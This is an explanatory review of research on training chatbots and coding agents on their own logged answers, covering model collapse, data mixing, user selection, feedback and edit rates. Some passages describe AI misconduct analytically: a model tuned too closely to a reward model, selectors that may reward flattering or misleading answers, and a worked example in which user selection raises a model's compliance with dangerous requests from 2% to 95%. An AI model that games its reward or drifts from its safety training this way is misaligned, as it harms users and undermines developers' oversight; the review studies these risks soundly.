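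*Position* shares two of its four authors, Schaeffer and Koyejo, with the original accumulation paper, so it isn't an independent assessment of accumulation. Its conditions describe pretraining on web data, and it concedes that other settings may matter. It also notes that, as far as its authors know, nobody has connected the choice between replacing and accumulating data to any definition of collapse except those based on average loss. The proof that accumulation protects against collapse therefore doesn't cover the tails of the distribution, which were the main concern of the people who expected recycling to do harm.

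### One outside example in each round

In 2026 several news outlets reported a much stronger claim, that a single human-made data point is enough to avoid collapse. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, for instance, attributed the finding to Yasser Roudi of King's College London. The research appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026, after Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) had set out the argument in a preprint, *Lost in Retraining*.

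It concerns exponential families, a class of fairly simple probability models that includes bell curves, biased coins and Poisson counts. Such a model gives an outcome s the probability

f(s) = exp(θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θ_Dφ_D(s)) / Z

where each φ measures some feature of the outcome, each θ is an adjustable parameter and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In each round, the experimenter draws M samples from the current model, adds m samples from an outside source and refits the parameters by maximum likelihood. If m is zero, the average of each feature wanders at random until it gets stuck and the samples no longer vary in that feature. If m is one, this can be avoided, however large M is.

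One outside example can matter even in a log of a billion. When a log has a large number of examples, M, random drift adds a variance of about 1/M in each round, and the pull of the outside example is also about 1/M. A larger log weakens both by the same factor, so the long-run balance between them doesn't change.

The result is weaker than the headlines suggest. Suppose a model originally opens 60% of its letters with "Dear" and the rest with "Hello", and each round adds m outside letters drawn from that same mixture. By the preprint's formula, the long-run share of "Dear" has a mean of 60% and a variance of 0.24/(2m + 1). With one outside letter per round, the standard deviation is 28 percentage points. The model would never get permanently stuck on one greeting, but it could spend long periods using almost nothing else. Holding the standard deviation to 5 points would take about 48 outside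 letters per round, regardless of the log's size.

Rare answers would do worse. If a phrase belongs in one letter out of 1,000, a single outside letter per round would supply it once every 1,000 rounds on average, and the loop would usually lack it. The outside letter must also arrive in every round, since adding one human-written letter only once would not have the same effect.

There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to language models. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and work in a very different regime. Scientific Frontline's *Stopping AI Model Collapse and Data Cannibalism* (2026) reports a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, which are also relatively simple, but says that tests on larger and more complex models are still to come. In a language model, a human answer on one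 subject, such as boilers, would presumably do little to preserve a rare fact about another, such as tax law.

The proof also assumes exact samples from the model. Sampling at a low temperature shifts the log towards common answers, and as the log grows, a fixed number of outside examples would soon be too few to correct that shift.

### When a small synthetic share stops further progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, made the main objection to mixing, in a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025. They also used linear regression, but they asked what happens if the whole training set grows while a fixed share p of it has machine-made labels. Those labels follow slightly wrong weights, and c² measures how wrong they are. With many more examples n than inputs d, the error on real data is approximately

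E ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, and the second stays where it is. Even if only 1% of the labels are synthetic, more data eventually stops helping.

How soon this happens depends on σ², c² and the synthetic share. If σ² and c² are both one, a 1% share adds 0.0001 to the error, which is less than the ordinary error until the developer has 10,000 examples per input. A 10% share adds 0.01, which equals the ordinary error at only 100 examples per input. The often-quoted 1% is therefore enough to keep the error from falling to zero, but the error that remains may be very small.

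The result depends heavily on c² staying fixed while the dataset grows without limit, as when a developer keeps collecting answers from one flawed model. If newer and better models write the later answers, c² should fall. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly list rising data quality among their realistic conditions, and they cite the accumulation proofs as evidence that error can stay bounded even when the share of real data falls towards zero.

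The two theorems are compatible. In the accumulation proof, the training set is ten times larger by generation 10 and the error is 55% higher. Gerstgrasser's group says this avoids collapse because the error is bounded. It looks like a failure by the standard of *Strong Model Collapse*, because the extra data has brought no improvement.

Dohmatob and colleagues also considered more sophisticated ways of mixing the data. One gives synthetic examples less weight, but the best weight approaches zero as real data become plentiful. Another repeatedly trains a model on a mixture with a fixed share of real data, then uses that model to generate new synthetic data for the next round. In simulations where half the data were real, five rounds restored the normal rate of improvement, but the models still did worse than models trained on the real half alone. These methods also require knowing which examples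 are synthetic. This is difficult with web data but much easier with a log, because the developer knows which turns its own model wrote, though not who wrote the text that users paste in.

The evidence from language models is weaker than the theorem. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on BabiStories, a set of simple stories written by another language model. They had it write new versions from the same prompts, sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1, and mixed these with the originals. With a moderate share of synthetic stories in the mix, loss fell more slowly as the number of training tokens grew. They expect the loss eventually to level off or fall only very slowly, but the experiment shows only the initial slowdown.

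When all the training data were synthetic, deeper GPT-2 models did better than shallower ones below about 10 billion training tokens and worse above about 30 billion. So a bigger successor isn't automatically safer, although these models are very small by current standards.

### Text from other developers' models

Other companies' models could supply information that a developer's own model lacks. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) tested this with three copies of OPT-350m, a 350-million-parameter model from Meta. One copy was fine-tuned on general science questions, one on grade-school mathematics and one on grade-school science. Over 15 further generations, each copy trained on some mixture of its original data and text that all three had written.

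Models trained without any generated text did poorly on each other's subjects. In one comparison, a model had a loss of about 3 on a task where the specialist's loss was about 2. When half the training data was generated text, the first model's loss fell to about 2. The models picked up one another's knowledge, but their performance also became more alike. In the accompanying theory, training only on generated text makes the variance of the estimates grow with every generation, as in the replace regime.

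The set-up probably exaggerates the benefit. Vu and colleagues took the prompts for the generated text from the models' private training sets, so the text was unusually well suited to passing on what each specialist had learned. A chatbot's log consists mostly of its own answers. Text from other companies' models gets in when users paste it, or through a product such as Copilot that offers several companies' models. This text is new to the model being trained, but it won't correct a mistake that all the models share.

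### Fresh prompts and fresh answers

Users add fresh prompts to a log every day, but the training targets in supervised fine-tuning are usually the answers, which the old model wrote. Suppose a tenant asks about a rule that came into force after the old model's training ended. If she doesn't explain the rule, the model's answer may be vague or wrong, and a successor trained on it learns to give the same kind of answer.

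*Strong Model Collapse* models this situation quite closely. The machine-labelled inputs in its theory are new draws from the same distribution as the real ones, and only their labels are wrong. An unlimited supply of new inputs therefore does not change the p²c² term. The algebra for a model training on its own exact samples leads to a similar conclusion, because the average push is zero for each prompt separately, including prompts nobody has typed before.

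Fresh prompts still show what people now want from the product. They can also bring in new information if a better model or people write new answers to them, or if pretraining trains the model to predict the users' words as well as the answers. But that information doesn't come from the old model's answers.

Older data also protects a model less if it appears only at an earlier stage of training. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. If a developer pretrained a model on that much text and then fine-tuned it on a billion tokens of logged answers, the answers would make up less than 0.01% of all the training text but 100% of the targets in the last stage. The accumulation proof assumes that the model fits all the data at once. Xie and Hu explain that when training is sequential, later material can overwrite what a network learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting.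 One common remedy is to mix some of the earlier examples into the later stage.

A company could therefore accumulate data in pretraining and replace it in fine-tuning. If it starts each generation from a pretrained model and fine-tunes only on the latest logs, all the fine-tuning answers come from the previous chatbot. Starting from a pretrained model would still limit the damage, since the model doesn't have to learn language or most facts from the logs. Adding older logs and the human-written answers that trained the first chatbot would bring fine-tuning closer to accumulating data.

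The results don't agree on how many fresh answers such a stage needs:

- Under accumulation, the developer needs no new human answers at all. It has to keep the original ones, whose share falls to 10% by generation 10 and continues towards zero.
- The *Physical Review Letters* result requires a number of outside examples per round, not a share, and the number depends on how much drift the developer will accept.
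- In *Strong Model Collapse*, unlimited improvement requires the fresh share to approach 100%. For a less ambitious target, the recycled share has to stay below the square root of the acceptable added error, divided by c. If c is one and the acceptable added error is 0.01, at least 90% of the answers must be fresh.

Xie and Hu likewise report an upper limit on how much synthetic data is safe, and that limit depends on the task. For a product log, it would depend mainly on how often the old model was wrong and whether the new model could learn the right answers from the rest of its training data.

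Some developers of open models disclose what their fine-tuning data contain. Ai2, a research institute, released the full fine-tuning mixes for its Tülu 3 and OLMo models and listed their sources, and Nvidia stated that over 98% of the alignment data for its Nemotron-4 340B model was synthetic. The privacy policies and help pages of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub don't give the synthetic share for models trained on their users' logs. Vu and colleagues, who traced the training data of the Llama, GPT and Phi models, found no specific information in the technical papers from after 2023. Without knowing the share of fresh answers and how often the logged answers are wrong, outsiders can't tell which of these results best describes those companies' models.

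## The view that users' selection turns recycling into improvement

The results on mixing treat all logged answers alike, whether or not they were useful, but users keep some answers and discard others. The tenant dropped the first draft of her letter and copied the second, and a programmer is more likely to keep code that works. If a developer trains only on answers that people kept, the next model learns from the old model's better answers.

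Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*. Two of them, Shumailov and Gal, also worked on the *Nature* paper that named model collapse, and they now point out that its experiments had no selection step. The argument mainly concerns the open web, where people post the answers that worked and developers collect the posts. A private log also contains the failures, so a developer has to pick out the successes with ratings, test results or a scoring model.

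### Why keeping good answers works like a reward

Let R be 1 if someone keeps an answer and 0 if not. Training only on kept answers multiplies each answer's push on the model by R. The probabilities cancel as before, so the average push becomes

E[R · ∇ log p(y|x)] = Σ_y R · ∇p(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y R · p(y|x) = ∇E[R]

Without R, the last sum is always one, so the average push is zero. With R, the sum is the probability that the model writes an answer someone keeps, and training raises that probability. This is REINFORCE, a basic rule of reinforcement learning from 1992. Fine-tuning averages over only the kept answers, which makes the push larger but doesn't change its direction.

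Suppose users keep every letter that opens with "Hello" but only half of those that open with "Dear". If the model writes "Dear" 60% of the time, the upward pushes on its odds of "Dear" average 0.12 (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4) and the downward pushes average 0.24 (0.4 × 0.6). The model moves towards "Hello", although nobody told the developer that users preferred it. Corrêa and colleagues call this kind of goal an implicit reward.

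The derivation covers one small step by the model that wrote the answers. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) gives the formula for a model that fits the kept answers perfectly. An answer that had probability p, and that the selector keeps with probability r, gets the new probability p · r / Z, where Z is the share of all answers that the selector keeps. Each generation multiplies the odds of a good answer by the keep rate for good answers divided by the keep rate for bad ones. If users keep 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, the odds double with each generation. A model that starts out right half the time would be right 67% of the time after one generation, 80% after two and 97% after five.

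A training set may also contain kept answers from older models. Corrêa and colleagues show that a kept answer then has a weight proportional to (1 − λ) + λ · q/p, where λ is the share of older answers and q/p is the older model's probability of writing the answer divided by the current model's. If λ is one half, an answer ten times as likely under the older model gets a weight of 5.5, compared with 1 for an answer equally likely under both. Training on old and new answers together therefore pulls the model back towards good answers that it had become less likely to write.

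### The planning experiment

Corrêa and colleagues tested selection on planning puzzles, where a program can check every answer. They used Qwen3 4B, a four-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba, and generated 1,000 tasks in each of three domains. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to restack two to ten blocks. In Rovers, it directs up to five robots that take samples and pictures on Mars and send back the results. In Sokoban, an agent must push up to seven boxes to their places on a grid without trapping them in a corner.

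The model attempted every task by writing out its reasoning and then a plan. A program called VAL checked the plans, and the experimenters discarded every attempt that failed. They pooled the valid attempts from all generations so far and kept at most one per task, choosing the one with the shortest plan and, if plans tied, the one with the least reasoning. They fine-tuned the original Qwen3 4B on the attempts they kept to produce the next generation. The table shows the average number of tasks solved over three runs. The last column shows the results when they trained on failed attempts as well.

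| Generation | Blocksworld | Rovers | Sokoban | Blocksworld, no selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52 | 41 | 33 | 52 |
| 1 | 110 | 131 | 58 | 71 |
| 2 | 132 | 201 | 73 | 82 |
| 3 | 149 | 207 | 80 | 84 |
| 4 | 142 | 192 | 94 | 84 |
| 5 | 154 | 206 | 97 | 79 |

After five generations, the models solved 196% more tasks in Blocksworld and Sokoban and 401% more in Rovers. They still failed on roughly 80% to 90% of the tasks, but they had become more consistent. In Rovers, for example, the number of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 1 to 105.

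Selection accounts for most, but not all, of the improvement in Blocksworld. Without selection, the fifth generation solved 27 more tasks than the original model, about a quarter of the gain with selection. It also trained on far more data, 4,017 attempts instead of 356. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to factors such as a better grasp of the planning language. The zero-push argument doesn't rule out this gain, since the model sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and each generation trained for two passes.

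The experimenters used the same tasks for training and testing, so the results may overstate how well the models would do on new requests. Memorisation can't fully explain the results, though. The pool held 356 attempts, with at most one per task, so earlier generations had solved about 356 different tasks between them. Generation 5 trained on those solutions but solved only 154 tasks in an average run.

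VAL is also much more reliable than most users, because it never accepts a plan that fails, while a person may keep an answer that only looks right. The preference for short plans is more realistic, since people probably favour simple solutions. It also affected the results, which got worse when the experimenters kept several attempts per task or broke ties at random. They ran the loop for up to ten generations and saw no sign of imminent collapse, but they leave open whether selection prevents collapse or only delays it.

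### How good the selector has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how many mistakes a selector can make before training on its choices does harm. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and a share p of the old model's answers is wrong. The selector keeps right answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ, so the kept set has right and wrong answers in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ. Right answers are in the majority as long as

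p < φ / (φ + ψ) = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

For a simple two-way classifier with unlimited data, they prove that the new model is always right if p is below this threshold and always wrong if p is above it.

| Selector | Highest error rate it can handle |
|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 50% |
| Keeps 80% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones | 67% |
| Keeps 80% of right answers, 20% of wrong ones | 80% |
| Keeps wrong answers twice as often as right ones | 33% |

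The last row could describe users who like confident or flattering answers. But the threshold wouldn't be as sharp for a chatbot, because the classifier can follow the majority among many similar examples, which a chatbot can't do when its log has only one answer to a question.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether a model could select the best of its own answers, and found that its confidence did not help. They trained a small network on 200,000 examples to compute eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. The network then produced 50 candidate answers to each new problem. On 60.4% of the problems, at least one candidate was correct to within 1%. The candidate that the network rated most probable was correct on only 19.2%, slightly worse than a single answer generated greedily.

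A second experiment used news summaries written by Meta's Llama-2. Training on unselected summaries produced a worse model than the one that wrote them, even with more data, but training on summaries selected by an imperfect judge could produce a better one. The newer Llama-3 was a worse judge of Llama-2's summaries than Llama-2 itself, so a developer can't assume that its latest model is the best judge of its old logs.

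The most discouraging results for selection come from code. Song and colleagues ran five rounds with four code models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote programs, a selection rule picked 5,000 of them, and the experimenters fine-tuned the model on those for 3,000 steps. They compared no selection with two kinds of rule:

- External rules accepted programs that Python could compile, or programs that were at least 50 tokens long and not too repetitive.
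- Self-judging rules took the top quarter of 20,000 programs by the model's own scores, using either how probable it found the program or how strongly it favoured the word "good" over "bad" as a verdict.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, a test of short programming tasks. It includes only the rule of each kind that did best on this test.

| Model | Before | No selection | Best external rule | Best self-judging rule |
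|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama 7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model scored far lower at the end than at the start. A program can run without doing what the user asked, and none of the rules tested whether its output was right, so they implicitly rewarded something other than correct code. In the last round with Qwen2.5-Coder, 89.8% of the programs that passed the compile check also ran, compared with 33.4% of programs with no selection and 32.0% with self-judging. The model trained with the compile check still lost almost three quarters of its original score.

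Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external checks. They prove that self-judging stops selecting anything once a model gives all its own programs the same score. In one case, a model's scores for its own programs rose while its test results fell. But their results only partly support the need for external checks. On HumanEval+, a programming test, self-judging did best for three of the four models. On MBPP+, another programming test, training without selection beat both of the listed selection rules for StarCoder2 and Code Llama.

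The planning and code studies differ in too many ways for their different results to be attributed to the selection rule alone. The planning study checked the whole answer, kept earlier successes and restarted from the original model each time. The code study checked less and kept training the same model on its newest output. Keeping earlier successes and training more gently might have helped the code models even if the selection rules had stayed the same.

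### Learning from the user's next message

Programs can't check most chatbot answers, but a user's next message often shows what was wrong. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used such messages from WildChat to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model from Meta. In about 27% of the users' messages, the user tried the request again and included some feedback. Llama used this feedback to rewrite the earlier answer, and direct preference optimisation then trained it to produce the revised answer rather than the old one.

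A second version works without feedback on the answer itself. Llama writes 64 new answers to a logged request, and a reward model, given a summary of the user's past preferences, picks the best and worst. The old answer isn't a training target in this version either.

The table gives win rates on two tests, both judged by AI. The first compares the model's answers with ChatGPT's original replies in held-out WildChat conversations. The second, AlpacaEval 2.0, uses standard instructions and corrects for answer length.

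| Training | Against ChatGPT's replies | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New answers written without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| New answers, general reward model | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| New answers, reward based on the user's history | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on what users said about earlier answers. Feedback accounts for 5.7 of the 19.5 points that the rewrites gained on the first test, and for almost none of the gain on AlpacaEval. Ten human participants also compared 50 answers each and preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

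The experiment leaves some doubt about how the method would work on a company's own logs. To avoid training on OpenAI's text, Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones written by Llama. Users' complaints were therefore about answers no longer in the data, and the substitutes may not have had the same faults. A developer with its own logs would not have this problem. The method also depends heavily on filtering. Without the filters that removed poor rewrites and other low-quality data, the gain on conversations like those in the log shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5.

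They also reported that average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users in that experiment were simulated and knew which step of a solution was wrong, because people had already marked the errors. Real users often can't give such precise feedback. Each model went through only one round of training, so the results don't show what would happen if its own answers were used to train it in the next round.

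Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on the old answer itself, but they don't teach the model to copy it. They show the model the user's next message, o, and check how this changes the probability of each token yᵢ in the old answer to conversation x:

Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) − log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely. When the tenant asks for a shorter letter, for example, the polite padding in the first draft should become less likely. If she had changed the subject instead, A would be close to zero for most tokens and the draft would have little effect on the model.

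One study trained four open models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations from a set chosen for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and it also improved by 0.8 to 2.5 points on tests of instruction-following, difficult prompts, creative writing and knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on the hard prompts.

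Ordinary fine-tuning on the same older answers lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9% and its knowledge score from 58.1% to 51.2%. Similar answers had helped WildLlama, but Qwen3-4B was already a capable chatbot, and some of the answers came from the older GPT-3.5. Users had also expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, so a more typical log might do less harm. Still, the result is a clear reason not to fine-tune a good model on a weaker predecessor's answers without selecting them.

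### What companies report from their products

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in a real product, in which Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind the user-made AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight versions came after the public launch in July 2024, and Meta compared each with the previous version in a seven-day randomised test. Seven of the eight increased both how many people used the characters and how much they used them. The largest increases were 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

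The loop recycles users' requests more than models' answers. For each logged request, the developers generated several new answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, if it was good enough. Some of those answers came from models with 405 billion parameters, while the deployed model had 70 billion, so part of the improvement may be due to distillation. Each version also started again from Llama 3.1 and trained on some of Llama's original fine-tuning data.

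Users did only part of the selecting. Nie and colleagues found that user signals were noisy even after heavy filtering, so they relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators. They also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and used those predictions to help choose the fine-tuning data.

Version 12, the one clear failure, was tuned too closely to the reward model. The reward model scored its answers above the previous version's on 70.7% of requests from users, an unusually high rate, but on only 43.7% of requests from internal testers. Use per person then fell by 2.9% in the live test. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% with the reward model as a warning sign. Even the successful versions show only that people used the product more, since Meta was optimising for engagement and not for accuracy or users' wellbeing.

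GitHub's claim that users accepted Copilot's suggestions more often after it was trained on Microsoft employees' data is weaker evidence. If the company selected accepted suggestions for training, then by the REINFORCE argument the acceptance rate should rise whether or not the code got better. The data also included code and comments that employees may have written themselves. These could have produced the improvement without any recycled suggestions, and outsiders can't separate this explanation from the first.

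### What selection can't do

Selection changes the odds among answers that the model already gives. In the formula p · r / Z, an answer with probability zero stays at zero, however much users would have liked it. Rare answers are also unlikely to be selected, because a set of 50 candidates has about a 0.5% chance of containing an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts.

The planning models may not be an exception, even though they learned to solve Blocksworld tasks with plans of up to 35 steps, while the original model mostly found plans of up to 20. A network can apply what it learns from one task to others, so practice on short plans could make a long one likely enough to appear for selection to reinforce it. The original model might also have found some of the longer plans if it had made many more attempts. *Phantom Gains* suggests that such progress has limits, since self-training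 there did almost nothing for problems that the base model had never solved.

Selection can also work against safety training. Suppose a model refuses 98% of requests for one kind of dangerous help and complies with the rest. If users keep half of the answers that comply but only 5% of the refusals, each generation multiplies the odds of compliance by ten. The compliance rate would rise from 2% to 17% after one generation, 67% after two and 95% after three. This assumes that each new model complies exactly as often as the kept answers do, and that the developer does nothing to restore the refusals.

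Corrêa and colleagues warn that an implicit reward could work against a model's safety training, and that biases in the selector could build up over generations. Kleine Buening and colleagues similarly warn that follow-up messages may reward misleading answers or ones that break the developer's rules. They suggest adding principles to the prompt the model uses to interpret the user's message. Meta uses more conventional protections in its character loop. It filters unsafe conversations out of the logs, adds safety examples to the training data and blocks the release of models that fail safety tests.

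None of these studies measured whether users' selection weakens safety training over several generations. The planning experiment implicitly rewarded valid plans for stacking blocks, directing rovers and pushing boxes, so there was no reason for the reward to conflict with any safety rule.

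## How much new information users' edits and corrections add

A user who rewrites part of an answer can add something the model would never write, which selecting among the model's answers can't do. How much new information users add depends on what they do with an answer.

| What the user does | Example | What a developer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites text | The tenant changes a sentence in her letter | The right wording, and where it belongs |
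| States a correction | She writes that the boiler failed on the 3rd | The right fact, but not a finished answer |
| Rates the answer | She clicks thumbs-down | Yes or no about the whole answer |
| Accepts the answer | She copies the letter | It was good enough, or she didn't check it |
| Says nothing | She closes the window | Almost nothing |

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. A replacement word carries −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to that word. If the model assigned equal probability to all 30 days of a month, the right date carries about 4.9 bits. A word with a probability of one in 1,000 carries about ten.

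Chat logs often lack the user's edited version. The tenant would probably copy her letter out of the chat and edit it in her email program, so the developer would have only the unedited draft. Coding tools can record more of the edits, because people often edit code in the same program that suggested it.

### Which tokens carry the user's information?

Suppose the tenant asks for a 400-token letter of complaint to her local council and edits it inside the product, so that the log holds both versions. She replaces 20 tokens:

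| Edit | Tokens | Useful to other users? |
|---|---|---|
| The date the boiler failed | 2 | No |
| Her address | 8 | No, and it is private |
| The right name for the council's repairs office | 6 | Yes, in the same town |
| A plainer opening phrase | 4 | Perhaps |

A developer who fine-tunes on the final letter trains on 400 tokens, 5% of which the tenant wrote. Only ten tokens, or 2.5%, might improve the answers other people receive. If the tenant had also deleted a paragraph, the developer could detect that only by comparing the final letter with the earlier version.

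Counting tokens understates how much the edits affect training, because unlikely tokens change the model more. If the edited tokens have an average loss of 7 bits (a probability just under 1%) and the untouched ones 0.5 bits, the 20 edits make up 42% of the letter's total loss. If users leave text in place regardless of quality, the updates from untouched tokens also tend to cancel out over many letters, unlike those from edits. A developer could use the loss mask to train on the edited tokens alone, but this would discard any approval the tenant gave the untouched text.

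That approval is hard to measure. Suppose 10% of the model's sentences contain an error, and the tenant checks each sentence with probability a and fixes every error she finds. The chance that an untouched sentence is wrong is then

0.1(1 − a) / (1 − 0.1a)

The chance is zero if she checks every sentence, 5.3% if she checks half of them, and 9.1% if she checks one in ten, which is barely lower than before she read the letter. The developer usually can't tell how many sentences she checked.

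### How much agent-written code do people change?

The best measurements come from programming, where researchers can compare an agent's output with the code the developer committed (saved to the project's history). Baumann and colleagues found that agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41.1% of sessions. People wrote all of it in 25.0% of sessions, and both contributed in the other 33.9%. The code people wrote is new data, but it may never enter the conversation log, and if the agent later opens the file, it normally serves only as context.

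They also traced what happened to agent-written lines in sessions where they could match those lines to a commit. The table leaves out sessions in which people wrote all the committed code. The last row is 100% minus the other three rows.

| Fate of the agent's code | All sessions | Both contributed | Agent wrote almost everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived into the commit | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
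| The agent rewrote it | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| People deleted it | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| People overwrote it | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

People deleted about ten times as much of the agents' code as they overwrote. A deletion shows a later model what to avoid but not what to write instead. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand to see whether people had moved or adapted the code, and in 92 cases it did not reappear in the commit in any form.

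The 59.4% figure counts a line as wasted even if the agent itself rewrote it. People kept 65.4% of the code that the agent had left in place by the end. Both figures are probably too high, because a developer who abandons an agent's work entirely may never upload the session. The survival figure has also risen quickly, from 44.3% in the April 2026 release of the data. That release covered 205 projects instead of 707 and relied more heavily on Claude Code, so better agents are only one possible reason for the rise.

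Survival also doesn't show that anyone approved of the code. When agents wrote almost everything, more of their code survived, but an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines. The rate was 0.15 when both agents and people contributed and 0.12 when people wrote all the code. Baumann and colleagues say that the higher survival rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny. The vulnerabilities are a reason to worry that people accepted code without checking it. A developer who used survival to select training data might therefore favour the code that people had checked least. This problem may be growing, since the share of sessions in which agents wrote almost everything rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

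Survival is also hard to measure once code has entered a project. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects and compared agent-written with human-written code in 88 analyses, varying choices such as how to track a moved line and whether renaming a variable counts as a change. Code from agents that work under supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and the measurement choices mainly affected how much longer.

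When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that code written by Devin, an autonomous agent, was changed sooner than human code. That number fell to 3 when they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together. People made most of the later changes to agents' code regardless of the statistical method. Those edits could be useful training data, but a log that ends with the session can't include them.

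Users also correct agents in words. Baumann and colleagues report that users push back in 50% of turns, a figure that covers only Claude Code and combines objections after about 46% of prompts with interruptions in 4.5%. They count changes of mind as pushback, along with corrections, refusals and reports that something doesn't work, so the figure doesn't measure how often the agent was wrong. They used a small language model to classify the prompts, and on a test set of 100, its labels for whether a prompt was pushback matched people's 79% of the time.

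A later model can often learn from a user's objection that something went wrong, but not what would have satisfied the user. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done, using 20,574 sessions that included an earlier release of SWE-chat. Only 9.33% of the episodes had a visible resolution, and 91.49% of those required an explicit correction from the developer. The study left out cases where developers silently rejected the work or fixed the code themselves, because chat logs don't show them.

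### How often do chatbot users point out mistakes?

Corrections are less common in ordinary chats. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, examined 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and kept 223 after removing offensive and non-English ones. They found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 conversations:

| Type of feedback | Cases |
|---|---|
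| Repeating or rephrasing the request | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | 13 |
| Praise or thanks | 9 |

Only 18 cases supplied a correction, so at most 8% of the conversations contained one. Feedback is also hard to find automatically. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model search the same conversations, and it marked 134 passages as feedback. Of these, 58 were right, though the researchers thought many of the other 76 were debatable. The model missed 43 of the 101 real cases.

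Most failures may draw no complaint from users. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It labelled 63% as failures of some kind. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The problem was visible in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed.

The 79% is hard to interpret, partly because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and so had no chance to react in the log. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. In the most common type of invisible failure, the user left abruptly, but the tenant who copied her letter and closed the window also left abruptly. Claude assigned the final labels from a list of signals that models had found in each conversation, without reading the conversation itself. Its labels matched GPT-5.4's 94% of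 the time, but this doesn't show that people would agree with them.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell considerably, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The second result was almost inevitable, because no user saw the new answers or could react to them.

### Is the feedback useful once a developer has found it?

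In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether models learn more from what users say in their feedback than from whether it is positive or negative. The content of the feedback helped on MT-bench's short questions but not on WildBench's longer, more complex ones. They concluded that feedback is useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) disagreed in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They asked models to revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback. In the first test, another model had inserted an error into each answer, so the researchers knew what needed fixing. The second test used answers and complaints from real conversations.

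| Test | Model revising the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The feedback clearly helped with the inserted errors. The results for real conversations are less certain, because "fixed" there means that a model judged the revision to have addressed the complaint, which is easier to achieve for a model that has read the complaint. The judge's agreement with human annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.81 for inserted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations.

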